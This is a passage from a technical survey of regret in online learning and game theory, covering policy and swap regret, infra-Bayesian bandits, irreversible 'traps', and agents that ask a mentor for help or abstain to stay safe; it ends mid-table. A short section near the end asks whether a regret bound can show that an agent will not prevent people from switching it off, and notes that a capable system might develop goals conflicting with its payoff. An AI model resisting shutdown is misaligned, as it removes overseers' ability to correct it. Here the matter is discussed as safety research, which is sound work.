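The first sum in external regret uses u_t(a_1, …, a_(t−1), a), the payoff from playing a in round t when the environment responds to the agent's actual earlier actions. Against tit-for-tat, policy regret is 300 − 104 = 196 for the agent that always defects and zero for the one that always cooperates.

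Arora and colleagues point out that an algorithm can also reduce its external regret by making the alternatives worse. Suppose that after one particular action, the environment gives no reward for any action in the next round. An agent that keeps repeating that action will have almost no external regret, although it has learned nothing about how to get more reward.

Sometimes no agent can have both low policy regret and low external regret. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) describes an environment that pays 0 if the agent's previous two actions differ. If they match, repeating the action pays 1/2 and switching pays 1. An agent that always repeats one action earns about 50 in 100 rounds and has almost no policy regret, but its external regret is about 50, because switching in any given round would have paid 1 instead of 1/2. An agent that alternates between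 two actions earns almost nothing, but it has almost no external regret, because every action then pays 0.

No algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against an environment with unlimited memory. Suppose there are two actions, and the environment is designed around the one the agent is more likely to take first. If the agent starts with that action, the reward is 0 in every later round, whatever the agent does. Otherwise, the reward is 1 in every later round. Only the first action affects the rewards, so the agent can't recover from a bad start by learning. Over 10,000 rounds, its expected total reward is at least about 5,000 lower than if it had always taken the other action. Its external regret is zero, because both actions give the same reward in any given round.

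An opponent can create the same problem with a reward. In an example from de Farias and Megiddo, the opponent lets the agent win every later round if its opening moves match a secret sequence. If the sequence has ten moves with two options each, the agent has one attempt and a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing it.

Learning becomes possible again if the environment remembers only the agent's last m actions. Tit-for-tat, for example, has m = 1. Arora and colleagues adapt an ordinary algorithm such as Exp3 by running it in batches:

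1. The algorithm picks an action.
2. The agent plays that action for τ rounds.
3. The algorithm receives the average payoff of the batch, as if it came from a single round, and picks again.

Only the first m rounds of a batch can reflect actions from the previous batch. The rest show how the environment treats an agent that keeps to the same action. If the original algorithm's external regret over J rounds is at most R(J), policy regret is at most

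τR(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ.

Longer batches reduce the second term because earlier actions affect fewer rounds, but they increase the first because the algorithm gets fewer chances to learn. For Exp3, the best batch length gives a bound that grows like T^(2/3). With two actions, m = 1 and a million rounds, each batch lasts about 47 rounds and the bound is about 42,700, or 0.043 per round. The same analysis gives a bound of about 3,100 on Exp3's external regret. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* credits Ofer Dekel and colleagues with a 2014 proof that no algorithm can improve on T^(2/3) growth under bandit feedback.

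But low policy regret does not guarantee cooperation. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* also proves that Hedge and Exp3 have low policy regret when they play against each other. Each adjusts so gradually that a short run of different moves by one would hardly have changed the other's behaviour. In the prisoner's dilemma, two such agents learn to defect and earn 1 per round instead of the 3 they would earn by cooperating.

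Policy regret still compares the agent with a single action played throughout. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) allows benchmark strategies that react to past moves. Two players who both use tit-for-tat have sublinear regret by this measure, although their external regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

Liu and colleagues prove that an agent can achieve sublinear regret of this kind only if the benchmark strategy changes slowly and neither it nor the opponent has perfect memory. Limiting memory to the last m rounds is not enough, because a player can use its recent moves to record older events. Their algorithms therefore rely on stricter conditions, mainly that the influence of older moves fades exponentially. Tit-for-tat can meet this condition if it sometimes makes mistakes, but the strict version does not,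 because a single past move can change the probability of a given reply from one to zero.

### Swap regret and correlated equilibrium

External regret can also miss mistakes unrelated to the opponent's reactions. Suppose an agent has three actions, and its payoff depends on whether the opponent chooses left or right.

| The agent's action | Payoff if left | Payoff if right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 |
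| B | 1 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 2 |

The other player earns 1 for choosing left against A, or right against B or C, and nothing otherwise. In 50 rounds the players choose A and left, and in another 50 they choose C and right. The agent earns 200 + 100 = 300. Playing only A or only B against the same moves would have earned 200, so its external regret is −100. Yet it played C half the time, although B always pays 1 more than C.

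*Swap regret* detects this mistake. For each action i, take the rounds in which the agent played i and find the action j that would have earned the most in those rounds:

swap regret = Σ over i of max over j of Σ over rounds with a_t = i of (u_t(j) − u_t(i)).

In the example, replacing C with B gains 50 and no replacement for A gains anything, so swap regret is 50.

The two kinds of regret correspond to two kinds of equilibrium. In both, a mediator draws a combination of actions at random from a known distribution and privately tells each player which action to take. The distribution is a *correlated equilibrium* if no player can gain by deviating after hearing its recommendation, as long as the others follow theirs. It is a *coarse correlated equilibrium* if no player can gain by committing to a single action before hearing the recommendation. The play in the example is a coarse correlated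 equilibrium but not a correlated one, because an agent told to play C would gain by playing B instead.

Players with low swap regret approach a correlated equilibrium without any mediator. Morrill (2022), in *Hindsight Rational Learning for Sequential Decision-Making*, gives a short proof:

1. Record what every player did in each of T rounds.
2. Let an imaginary mediator pick one of these rounds at random and recommend to each player the action it took in that round.
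3. If a player follows a rule such as "when told C, play B", its expected gain is the total that the rule would have gained over the recorded rounds, divided by T.
4. No such rule would have gained more than the player's swap regret. So if every player's swap regret is at most f(T), nobody can gain more than f(T)/T by deviating.

If swap regret is sublinear, f(T)/T falls to zero. With external regret, the same proof covers only rules that replace every recommendation with one fixed action, so it gives a coarse correlated equilibrium. Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (2023), in *From External to Swap Regret 2.0*, consider this kind of equilibrium too weak for many purposes, because a player's recommendation can reveal what the others are about to do.

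Low swap regret is harder to achieve than low external regret. To reduce average regret to ε with N actions, standard algorithms need about (ln N)/ε² rounds for external regret and (N ln N)/ε² for swap regret. With a million actions and ε = 0.1, that is roughly 1,400 rounds against 1.4 billion, ignoring constant factors. Dagan and colleagues found an algorithm that, for any fixed ε, needs a number of rounds that grows only as a power of ln N. The exponent grows in proportion to 1/ε, so the algorithm is useful mainly when there are very many actions and a rough guarantee is enough. The guarantee also requires that the agent be evaluated on its probabilities over actions. If the agent has to play a single action each round, it still needs about N/ε² rounds.

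Swap regret also holds the other players' moves fixed, so it does not solve the problem with tit-for-tat. An agent that always defects has no swap regret, and two players who always defect are in a correlated equilibrium.

### Environments that no hypothesis describes exactly

An agent could try to predict reactions by learning a model of its environment. The standard guarantees for Bayesian learning assume that one of the agent's hypotheses is true or close to true. This assumption is unlikely to hold if the environment contains people or programs as complex as the agent. A Bayesian agent may then become confident in a false hypothesis and keep making bad choices.

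*Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel set out in 2020, uses hypotheses that describe only part of the environment. For the rest, each hypothesis gives a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions, and the agent judges each option by its worst expected payoff over that set. This is maximin applied to probability distributions. A credal set is closed and convex, so it contains every mixture of its members. Including the mixtures does not change the worst expected payoff, because an average can't be lower than the lowest value averaged.

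The Ellsberg paradox shows what credal sets can express. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People usually value a $100 bet on either colour more if the ball comes from the first urn. No single prior explains this, because the probabilities of red and black in the second urn must add up to 1. If the credal set instead includes every probability of red from 0.3 to 0.7, the worst-case expected value of a bet on either colour is $30 for the second urn and $50 for the first.

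Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, applies this to bandit problems. Each arm has a fixed credal set that the agent does not know. When the agent pulls an arm, the environment may draw the outcome from any distribution in that arm's set, and its choice may depend on everything that has happened so far. Let V be the highest expected payoff that any arm guarantees. Regret after T rounds is

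TV − (the agent's expected total payoff if the environment does its worst within the sets).

The benchmark is therefore an agent that knew the credal sets from the start, but not which distributions the environment would use.

One of Kosoy's examples is a program that sets the traffic lights in a small town. Residents make a fixed average number of leisure trips, but the split between the beach and the cinema varies unpredictably and may depend on the lights. The program can learn the average number of trips and then choose the settings that keep waiting times lowest under the worst split. UCB doesn't fit this problem because the payoffs aren't stable. Standard algorithms for adversarial payoffs don't fit either, because there are infinitely many settings and a small change to one light could suddenly send drivers elsewhere.

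Kosoy's algorithm adapts the optimism of UCB. Among the hypotheses that still fit the evidence, it finds the one with the highest guaranteed reward and plays the corresponding arm. If the rewards are at least that high, the agent has no reason to switch arms, even if the hypothesis is wrong. If they keep falling short, the agent can rule the hypothesis out. For suitable classes of hypotheses, regret grows roughly like √T, and the growth can be as slow as logarithmic if there is a clear gap between the best arm and the others.

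These results require hypotheses with a regular, linear structure, and usually some feedback besides the payoff. Kosoy warns that hypotheses that only set limits on an arm's expected payoff often lead to poor bounds. Later work looks for more general results. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) bounds regret using a measure of how much the agent could lose under hypotheses that it can barely tell apart by acting. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) considers how much computation such learning takes when the agent must also learn the credal set.

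### Experiments with worst-case agents

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small infra-Bayesian agent and tested it on simple problems. In one, each of two arms pays either 1 or 0. The probability of a payoff of 1 can change every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The agent knows these ranges but not how the environment sets the probabilities within them.

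The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of 0.4 per round. It does this even if arm 1 has given higher rewards for a long time. Given the agent's information, this is the right choice for maximising the guaranteed reward, because an adversary could keep arm 1's rewards high until the agent switched and then lower them. The agent may still miss out on 0.3 per round if arm 1 gives its highest average reward and arm 2 its lowest. An agent that always pulled arm 1 could miss out on 0.5 per round.

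This is weak evidence against Bayesian agents, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge. Their Bayesian agents were certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, and an agent that considered all the combinations equally likely would also have chosen arm 2.

In a second experiment, the agent had to learn which of two arms gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and which does so with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the arm with the 0.7 probability also has a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to the world being risky. The table shows median regret over 100 rounds, measured against an agent that knew the true world.

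| Share of risky worlds | Infra-Bayesian agent | Bayesian agent with the correct prior | Bayesian agent that thought 1% of worlds were risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 | 609.6 |
| 1% | 39.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

When most worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with the correct prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. When most worlds were safe, it lost 39.6 by choosing the worse arm 99 times out of 100. The wrong prior had to be extreme to make the Bayesian agent do so badly in the mostly risky case. Each pull of the higher-reward arm gains 0.4 in a safe world and loses 9.6 in a risky one, so a Bayesian agent that could tell the arms apart would avoid that arm if it gave risky worlds a probability above 4%.

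Aryal and colleagues also tested an environment that responds to the agent's policy before the agent acts. In their version of *Newcomb's problem*, the agent can take a closed box alone or together with an open box containing $1. The closed box contains $10 if a predictor expected the agent to take it alone, and nothing otherwise. With a perfect predictor, taking only the closed box earns $1,000 over 100 rounds, and taking both earns $100. The worse policy again has the lower external regret. This is because external regret treats the contents of the boxes as fixed, so taking both always earns $1 more, and an agent that takes only the closed box has a regret of $100 after 100 rounds. The infra-Bayesian agent took only the closed box, which is the best policy, whenever the predictor was right more than 55% of the time. It knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so the test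 did not show that it could learn them.

### Is the guaranteed payoff too low a benchmark?

Kosoy describes comparing the agent with a guaranteed payoff as a "weaker notion of regret" that one accepts in order to assume less about the environment. Morrill calls maximin strategies "unrealistically pessimistic" in games with many players, because they are designed for the case where everyone else ignores their own interests and colludes against one player. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that assumes nothing about its opponent can guarantee only 1 per round. The agent that always defects against tit-for-tat therefore has no regret relative to this guaranteed payoff either.

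The main reply is that no agent can learn to meet a much higher benchmark in every environment. The environment where the first move has a permanent effect is one example. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (2022) gives another, in which a player's partner follows one of two strategies. A player who made the right choice from the start could average 2 per round. A player who doesn't know the partner's strategy can do no better than choose at random between two replies, which averages 1.5 per round against either strategy.

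The reply succeeds against benchmarks that are meant to work in every environment, but agents can often learn to get more than the guaranteed payoff. In the two-armed experiment, always pulling arm 2 guarantees an expected total of 4,000 over 10,000 rounds. Exp3's regret bound for two arms is 167, so it guarantees at least 3,833. If arm 1 kept yielding 0.7 per round, Exp3 would get at least 6,833, while the infra-Bayesian agent might still get only 4,000. Lowering the guarantee by 167 for a possible gain of more than 2,800 seems a good trade unless the agent cares only about the worst case. De Farias and Megiddo note that regret-minimising algorithms achieve at least the maximin payoff in the long run. Kosoy's approach is more useful where such algorithms have no good guarantee, as with the traffic lights.

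The guaranteed payoff also rises if the agent can justify more specific hypotheses. Suppose each arm is a plan for ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, and the agent hypothesises that the opponent plays tit-for-tat. Cooperating throughout earns an average of 2.7 to 3 per round, and defecting throughout earns 1 to 1.4, depending on how the previous plan ended. Cooperation now has the higher guarantee, and an agent that always defects has a regret of at least 1.3 per round. The benchmark is therefore more demanding when the designer can safely assume more about the environment.

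## Mistakes that cannot be undone

Suppose an agent must walk through one of two doors and cannot come back. One door leads to a payoff of 1 in every round and the other to a payoff of 0, but the agent does not know which is which. If it takes the left door with probability q, its expected regret over T rounds is (1 − q)T when the left door is the good one and qT when the right door is. These add up to T, so at least one of them is T/2 or more. Tossing a fair coin gives T/2 in both cases, and no rule can guarantee less.

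*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent cannot solve it by learning, because it finds out which door was better only after going through one. A prior helps only as far as it is accurate. If the left door is the good one 90% of the time, an agent that knows this still has an expected regret of T/10, which grows in proportion to T.

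The bad room is a *trap*, which Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, defines as a situation that, once reached, forces regret to grow at least in proportion to the number of rounds. Not every irreversible step leads to a trap. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives the example of mixing cream into coffee, and notes that an irreversible change doesn't matter if what follows is just as rewarding.

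### Why most guarantees assume a way back

Regret guarantees for agents that move between situations usually concern a *Markov decision process*. In each round the agent sees its current situation and takes an action, and these determine its payoff and the probability of each possible next situation. (Researchers call the situations "states", but unlike the states in the earlier payoff tables, the agent can see which one it is in.) As Plaut and colleagues explain, most guarantees avoid the problem of the two doors in one of three ways:

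- The environment restarts at regular intervals, so no mistake lasts beyond one *episode*.
- The agent can get from any situation to any other. Researchers call such an environment *communicating*.
- Regret compares the agent only with what it could still achieve from its current situation. An agent in the bad room then has no further regret, because every action there pays 0.

In a communicating environment, the regret from a mistake depends on how long the agent takes to get back. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a lower limit on regret that grows like √(SAdT) for S situations, A actions and T rounds. Here d is the *diameter*, the average number of rounds the fastest route takes between the two situations furthest apart. With 20 situations, 5 actions and a million rounds, √(SAdT) is about 32,000 if the diameter is 10 and about 316,000 if it is 1,000. A trap has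 no route out, so it makes the diameter infinite, and guarantees that depend on the diameter no longer apply.

An agent that explores as if every mistake were reversible will probably fall into a trap, a state it cannot recover from. Suppose it picks one of five actions at random in 1% of rounds, and one of the five is fatal. The risk is 0.2% per round, so its chance of surviving is about 14% over 1,000 rounds and about 2 in a billion over 10,000. Kosoy points out that algorithms with low episodic regret in a wide enough range of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

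Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that an agent whose performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment ends up "destroyed" or "incapacitated" with probability 1, under an assumption about the true environment. Roughly, the agent can never stop testing actions that look bad, because in some environment one of them is the best. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores by following a mentor and does so more often when it expects to learn more. Mentee is guaranteed only to approach the mentor's performance, but it outperformed a weak mentor in a simple environment.

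### Delegating to an advisor

In Kosoy's model, the agent can either act itself or delegate the round to an advisor. If it delegates, it sees both the advisor's action and the result. The advisor must meet two conditions in every situation:

- It never takes an action that lowers the best payoff achievable in the long run.
- It has more than some small probability ε of taking an action that is best in the long run.

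The advisor can therefore be far from expert. In a bandit problem without traps, even an advisor that chooses at random can qualify, so an agent that always delegated to it could have high regret.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes both how the environment responds and how the advisor behaves. It then works as follows:

1. Draw a hypothesis at random according to current beliefs, and follow the best policy for it for a fixed number of rounds.
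2. Before each action, check whether the advisor might take that action here under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action counts as safe, so take it. Otherwise, delegate.
3. After each round, update the beliefs and delete any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold.

In the two-door example, one hypothesis is that the left door is good and the advisor would take it. The other is that the right door is good and the advisor would take that one. Suppose the agent draws the first hypothesis and plans to go left. Under the second hypothesis the advisor would never go left, so the agent delegates. The advisor takes the good door, and the agent has zero regret after one delegation.

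The agent delegates only when some hypothesis implies that its planned action may be unsafe, and the advisor's choices then help to narrow down the list of hypotheses. Because the list is finite, the agent has a limited amount to learn. The agent also deletes unlikely hypotheses so that it does not delegate forever because of a remote possibility, at a small risk of deleting the true one.

Kosoy multiplies a payoff n rounds in the future by γⁿ, where γ is slightly below 1, so the agent effectively plans for about H = 1/(1 − γ) rounds. Total regret grows no faster than H^(3/4), and the number of delegations grows like H^(1/4). If H is 100 million, regret is about a million (0.01 per round) and there are about 100 delegations, ignoring constant factors. But those factors are large. The worst-case regret bound grows with the number of hypotheses N like N^1.5, so 100 hypotheses make it a thousand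 times higher, which is more than the total payoff available unless H is at least about 10^12. The agent also has to know H in advance to set the threshold and the number of rounds in step 1.

The guarantee fails if the advisor sometimes enters traps, because the agent may then treat a fatal action as safe. If the advisor never takes the best action, the agent may never learn that it is safe. If none of the agent's hypotheses is true, the agent may trust a false one about the environment and the advisor.

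### Asking when the situation is unfamiliar

A finite list of hypotheses is a severe restriction for a surgical robot, which never sees exactly the same patient twice. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) instead assumes that the agent can transfer what it learns between similar situations. The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The product of these payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether, and regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's.

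Plaut and colleagues require total regret, not just regret per round, to approach zero as the number of rounds T grows. This standard is stricter than sublinear regret, and they adopt it because small risks accumulate. Suppose the agent has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in each of 10,000 rounds, while the mentor is perfectly safe. The agent's average payoff is only 0.01 below the mentor's, but its chance of surviving all 10,000 rounds is practically zero. The agent never sees the probabilities of catastrophe and learns only by asking the mentor, who shows it what to do in the current situation.

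An agent can cause a catastrophe even when it can ask a perfectly safe mentor for help. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of time steps T, worst-case regret tends to 1, so in the worst case the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other slightly dangerous, and the agent learns nothing about the other sections from an answer in one.

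Suppose there are 10,000 equally common sections, and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. If half of its guesses are wrong and a wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is at most about 1 in 77,000.

The agent can do better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. For example, if the mentor is a driver who slows down whenever visibility falls below some threshold, the agent only has to learn that threshold. The guarantee covers rules of this kind if the situations the agent meets involve some randomness, so that an adversary cannot choose each level of visibility exactly.

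The algorithm combines Hedge with a test of familiarity:

1. Use Hedge to draw one of the policies the mentor might be following, and find the action it recommends.
2. If the mentor has already chosen that action in a sufficiently similar situation, take it. Otherwise, ask the mentor.
3. In a small random share of rounds, ask anyway, and reduce the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.

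Hedge limits the number of wrong actions, and the familiarity test limits the harm each one can do. Suppose a doctor has advised an AI system about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, and the next patient has a 3.1 mm spot. If reusing advice adds at most 0.2 to the risk for each millimetre of difference, reusing it here adds at most 0.02. With the right settings, both total regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help tend to zero as the number of rounds, T, grows.

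| Assumption | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The mentor is almost always safe | The agent does as well as the mentor, and both cause a catastrophe |
| Advice that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones | A single wrong action may be fatal, and the agent cannot avoid all of them |
| The agent can measure how similar two situations are | It does not know when to ask |
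| The mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn | The agent must go on asking in a substantial share of rounds, or it will almost certainly cause a catastrophe |

### Earning reward as well as staying safe

An agent can avoid every catastrophe and still achieve very little. In their 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extend the method to agents that also need to earn rewards, in Markov decision processes with traps and infinitely many situations. Regret is now the mentor's expected total payoff minus the agent's, with each following its own path from the same start. If the mentor takes the good door and the agent takes the bad one, the agent's regret is almost T. The proof has three steps:

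1. Start with an algorithm that learns the mentor's policy by seeing the right answer after every round. Modify it to ask in a random share of rounds, which increases the number of mistakes by a limited amount.
2. Add the familiarity test, so that each mistake adds little risk.
3. Show that the agent's total payoff falls short of the mentor's by at most T + 1 times its total added risk.

The third step works because the agent never sees the risks, so its behaviour cannot depend on which outcomes count as catastrophes. The guarantee therefore holds for every definition of catastrophe that fits the similarity assumption. This prevents the agent from ending up in bad situations much more often than the mentor would.

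Suppose one number between 0 and 1 describes each situation, the added risk is at most the distance between situations, and the original algorithm makes at most one mistake. Over a million rounds, the agent asks the mentor at random about 32,000 times and makes at most about 32 mistakes on average. Each mistake adds at most 0.001 to the risk, or 0.032 in total. The agent therefore earns at most about 32,000 less than the mentor, or 0.03 per round. The familiarity test adds some questions, but far fewer than 32,000.

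The guarantee is much weaker when each situation takes more numbers to describe. With n numbers, the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+2)). Ignoring constant factors, reducing this share to 10% takes about 10,000 rounds when n is 1 and about 10^22 when n is 10. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest giving the agent a set of examples at the start. They also note that the method requires the agent to recognise unfamiliar situations perfectly, which is still an unsolved problem.

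Kosoy's agent can outperform its advisor, who needs to choose the best action only occasionally. The agent in the 2025 paper aims only to match its mentor, but it can handle situations it has never seen.

### Caution without a mentor

Giving every AI system a human mentor may be impractical. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with an option to abstain, which always gives a reward of 0. The agent's other option is to follow an existing policy whose reward is at most 1 but has no lower limit. The policy does well in a familiar situation, and its reward changes by at most L for each unit of distance from there. If the reward is 0.5 in the familiar situation and L is 0.1, it is at least 0.2 at a distance of 3 but could be as low as −9.5 at a distance of 100.

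Liaw and Plaut prove that an agent that always follows the policy in the first round can have infinite expected regret if extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough. Many standard bandit algorithms take this risk because they begin by trying every action. Liaw and Plaut propose an agent that follows the policy only within a trusted region around the familiar situation, and avoids any part of that region where evidence shows the policy is harmful. The region is larger when the agent has more rounds to play. If the situations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the agent's regret is sublinear.

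But caution cannot guarantee sublinear regret if every situation is far from the familiar one. The agent learns nothing about the policy by abstaining, and it could lose as much in a single attempt as it could gain in all the remaining rounds. This is much the same problem as the two doors.

### Planning for the worst k of N reward functions

An agent may not know in advance which of its options are safe. Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, study an agent that learns from rewards in a familiar environment and then has to act in an unfamiliar one without further feedback. They train many neural networks to predict rewards from the same data, each with a different random starting point. The networks tend to agree about familiar situations and disagree about unfamiliar ones. The agent uses these disagreements to plan:

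1. Draw N of the learned reward functions at random.
2. Find the k functions under which the current policy does worst, and average them.
3. Improve the policy against this average, then repeat.

An agent that plans for the worst k of N reward functions maximises expected payoff if k equals N, and comes close to maximin if k is 1 and N is large. Suppose the agent can either name the digit in an image or ask for help, which pays 0.25 under every reward function. Naming the digit pays 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 or 0, depending on which of four reward functions is correct. The average is 0.45, so an agent that plans for all four names the digit. The average of the worst two is 0.05, so an agent that plans for those asks for help.

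The third step uses *counterfactual regret minimisation*, or CFR, which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2008. CFR runs a separate no-regret learner at each decision point. Each learner calculates payoffs as if the agent had acted to reach that point, even if the current policy would rarely get there. An action's *counterfactual regret* is the payoff from taking it there minus the payoff from following the current policy.

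The learner adds up these regrets over the repetitions and chooses each action with a probability proportional to its positive total, a rule called *regret matching*. If the agent in the example starts by choosing at random, its expected payoff under the average of the worst two functions is 0.15. Its regret is −0.1 for naming the digit and 0.1 for asking for help, so it asks for help next time. When every learner has sublinear regret, the whole policy does too.

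Mohammedalamen and colleagues simplify CFR by using ordinary expected payoffs from each situation. They prove that the simplified method also works for tasks with no fixed end, provided the agent knows where its actions lead and is uncertain only about rewards.

In this method, the agent calculates regret using its own models, so it does not have to make real mistakes to learn. It is cautious because it plans for the worst reward functions. CFR is just a way to find that cautious policy.

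### Experiments with learned caution

In the first task, an agent received a reward of 1 for naming a handwritten digit correctly, 0 for naming it wrongly and 0.25 for asking for help. Mohammedalamen and colleagues then showed agents pictures of clothes and letters. An agent that maximised predicted reward asked for help with less than 2% of the clothes, while one that planned for the worst 1 of 20 reward functions asked for help with 29%.

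The cautious agent asked for help much more often when it planned for each image separately, doing so for 89% of clothes images and 68% of letters. When it planned for all the images together, it looked for the reward functions that were worst on average, which were not necessarily the worst for each image. It asked for help with less than 2% of familiar digits. The letters it treated as digits included "o" and "s", which look like 0 and 5.

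The agents needed enough training data to learn caution. In a version with noisy rewards, planning for worse cases did not make agents more cautious when they had trained on only 1% of the digits, because they had not seen enough to learn that asking for help always gave about the same reward. When they had trained on 10% of the digits, it did make them ask for help more often.

Other tasks had no obvious safe action. In one, naming the digit 0 gave a reward of 1 if correct and a penalty of about 0.22 if wrong, while naming 9 gave a reward of 10 or a penalty of about 1.22. When shown clothes instead of digits, the more cautious agents chose lower digits, which had smaller rewards and penalties. In another version, asking for help was worthwhile only when a signal showed that help was available. The cautious agents often asked when the signal was on and never when it was off.

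The last task was a simple driving game. During training, obstacles appeared only beside the road, and the penalty for hitting one increased with speed. In the test, obstacles also appeared on the road. Ordinary agents almost always drove at full speed, as they had in training. Cautious agents drove more slowly, hit fewer obstacles and hit them at lower speeds, because some of their reward functions predicted penalties for collisions on the road too.

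These results show that an agent can learn caution without a list of dangers, but none of the tasks contained a trap. The method also cannot choose between the two doors, since the worst case is the same for both. It needs an option that is safer than the others under the reward functions it considers, and planning for the worst of these functions does not help if they all wrongly predict that a fatal action is harmless. The agent also has to know where its actions lead, which is often unclear in an unfamiliar environment.

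### Can a mentor or a proof make an agent safe?

Mentors can make mistakes without noticing. Suppose a surgeon has used a technique 20 times, and each use has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing the patient. There is a 98% chance that no patient has died, so the technique looks safe. If an AI system learns the technique and uses it 1,000 times, the chance of at least one death is 63%. The surgeon's technique violates Kosoy's assumption that the advisor never enters traps.

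The guarantees of Plaut and colleagues allow for such mistakes because they compare the agent with the mentor. The surgeon would also have a 63% chance of causing a death in 1,000 operations, so the agent has no regret for doing the same. This makes the guarantees worth much less. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and may be better avoided if no such mentor exists.

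A mentor who acts safely in ordinary situations may also fail to recognise a trap in a situation that the agent's own plans have created. Asking for help then helps little, because the situation is unfamiliar to the mentor too. The designer could require the agent to explain its plans first, but the mentor would need to be able to understand and rely on the explanations.

It is also unclear how much a regret bound can prove about safety. Consider an argument that an agent will not stop people from switching it off:

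1. Preventing people from switching it off would greatly reduce the agent's payoff.
2. A proof shows that the agent has low regret.
3. So the agent will not prevent people from switching it off.

The objection is that the second step may already assume what the argument is meant to show. Kosoy's proof covers an algorithm that updates its beliefs over a list of hypotheses and then follows the best policy for one of them. A more capable system might develop goals of its own while learning, and those goals might conflict with its payoff. To prove that such a system has low regret, someone would first have to show that it still pursues its payoff, and that may be the hardest part of making it safe.

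One reply is that a regret bound is a standard that does not depend on how an agent works inside. If a system meets the bound and the payoff counts every harm that matters, the system cannot often do serious harm that the benchmark would have avoided, whatever its goals. This is a good reason to look for such bounds, but it does not show that any particular system satisfies one.

A second reply is that every guarantee has to assume something about safety, because the two-door example shows that no agent can learn to avoid every trap by itself. These assumptions are useful if people can check them more easily than they can check the agent. For example, a hospital can examine a surgeon's record before letting an AI system learn from that surgeon, although a short record would not reveal a 1 in 1,000 risk. No such record exists for a task that no human has done.

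## When the agent cannot see its own payoffs

The cautious agents of Plaut and colleagues never see the risks they run, so they have to learn from a mentor's advice. An agent can also stop seeing much more ordinary payoffs. Suppose a supervisor scores each decision an email-sorting program makes, then leaves the room. The program gets no more scores, but its task has not changed, because the supervisor would still give the same scores if present. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) uses a case like this to distinguish a reward from the agent's observation of it.

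Regret counts every payoff, whether or not the agent sees it. How far the agent can reduce its regret depends on what keeps the payoff out of sight:

- The agent misses the payoff this time. The supervisor is out today but will score similar emails tomorrow.
- The agent can see the payoff at a cost. It can call the supervisor back, which interrupts the supervisor's other work.
- No experiment could reveal the payoff. The supervisor has a preference but never states it, and nothing the agent can observe depends on it.

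### Partial monitoring

In *partial monitoring*, an agent chooses repeatedly and gets feedback that need not reveal its payoff even for the action it took, which bandit feedback always does. Two tables, both known to the agent from the start, define the problem. The *loss table* lists the agent's loss for each combination of action and outcome, and the *feedback table* lists what the agent sees. An adversary fixes the outcomes in advance, and after each round the agent sees only the feedback table's entry for its action and that round's outcome. Regret here means external regret.

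Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018), in *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, illustrate this with a spam filter that can answer "don't know". In the example of the supervisor's office, the equivalent is calling the supervisor back, which incurs a loss of c.

| Action | Loss if spam | Loss if legitimate | Feedback if spam | Feedback if legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark as spam | 0 | 1 | nothing | nothing |
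| Mark as legitimate | 1 | 0 | nothing | nothing |
| Call the supervisor | c | c | "spam" | "legitimate" |

After marking an email, the program cannot tell whether it lost 0 or 1. It learns the right label only by calling.

### Four rates of regret

In games with finitely many actions and outcomes, the lowest worst-case regret an algorithm can guarantee grows with the number of rounds, T, in one of four ways. *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (Antos, Bartók and colleagues, 2011) proved this for almost all games with two outcomes, and Lattimore and Szepesvári completed the classification for all finite games. The email game covers all four cases as the price of a call changes. The last column leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

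| Type of game | Version of the email game | Growth of regret | T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Calls are free | 0 | 0 |
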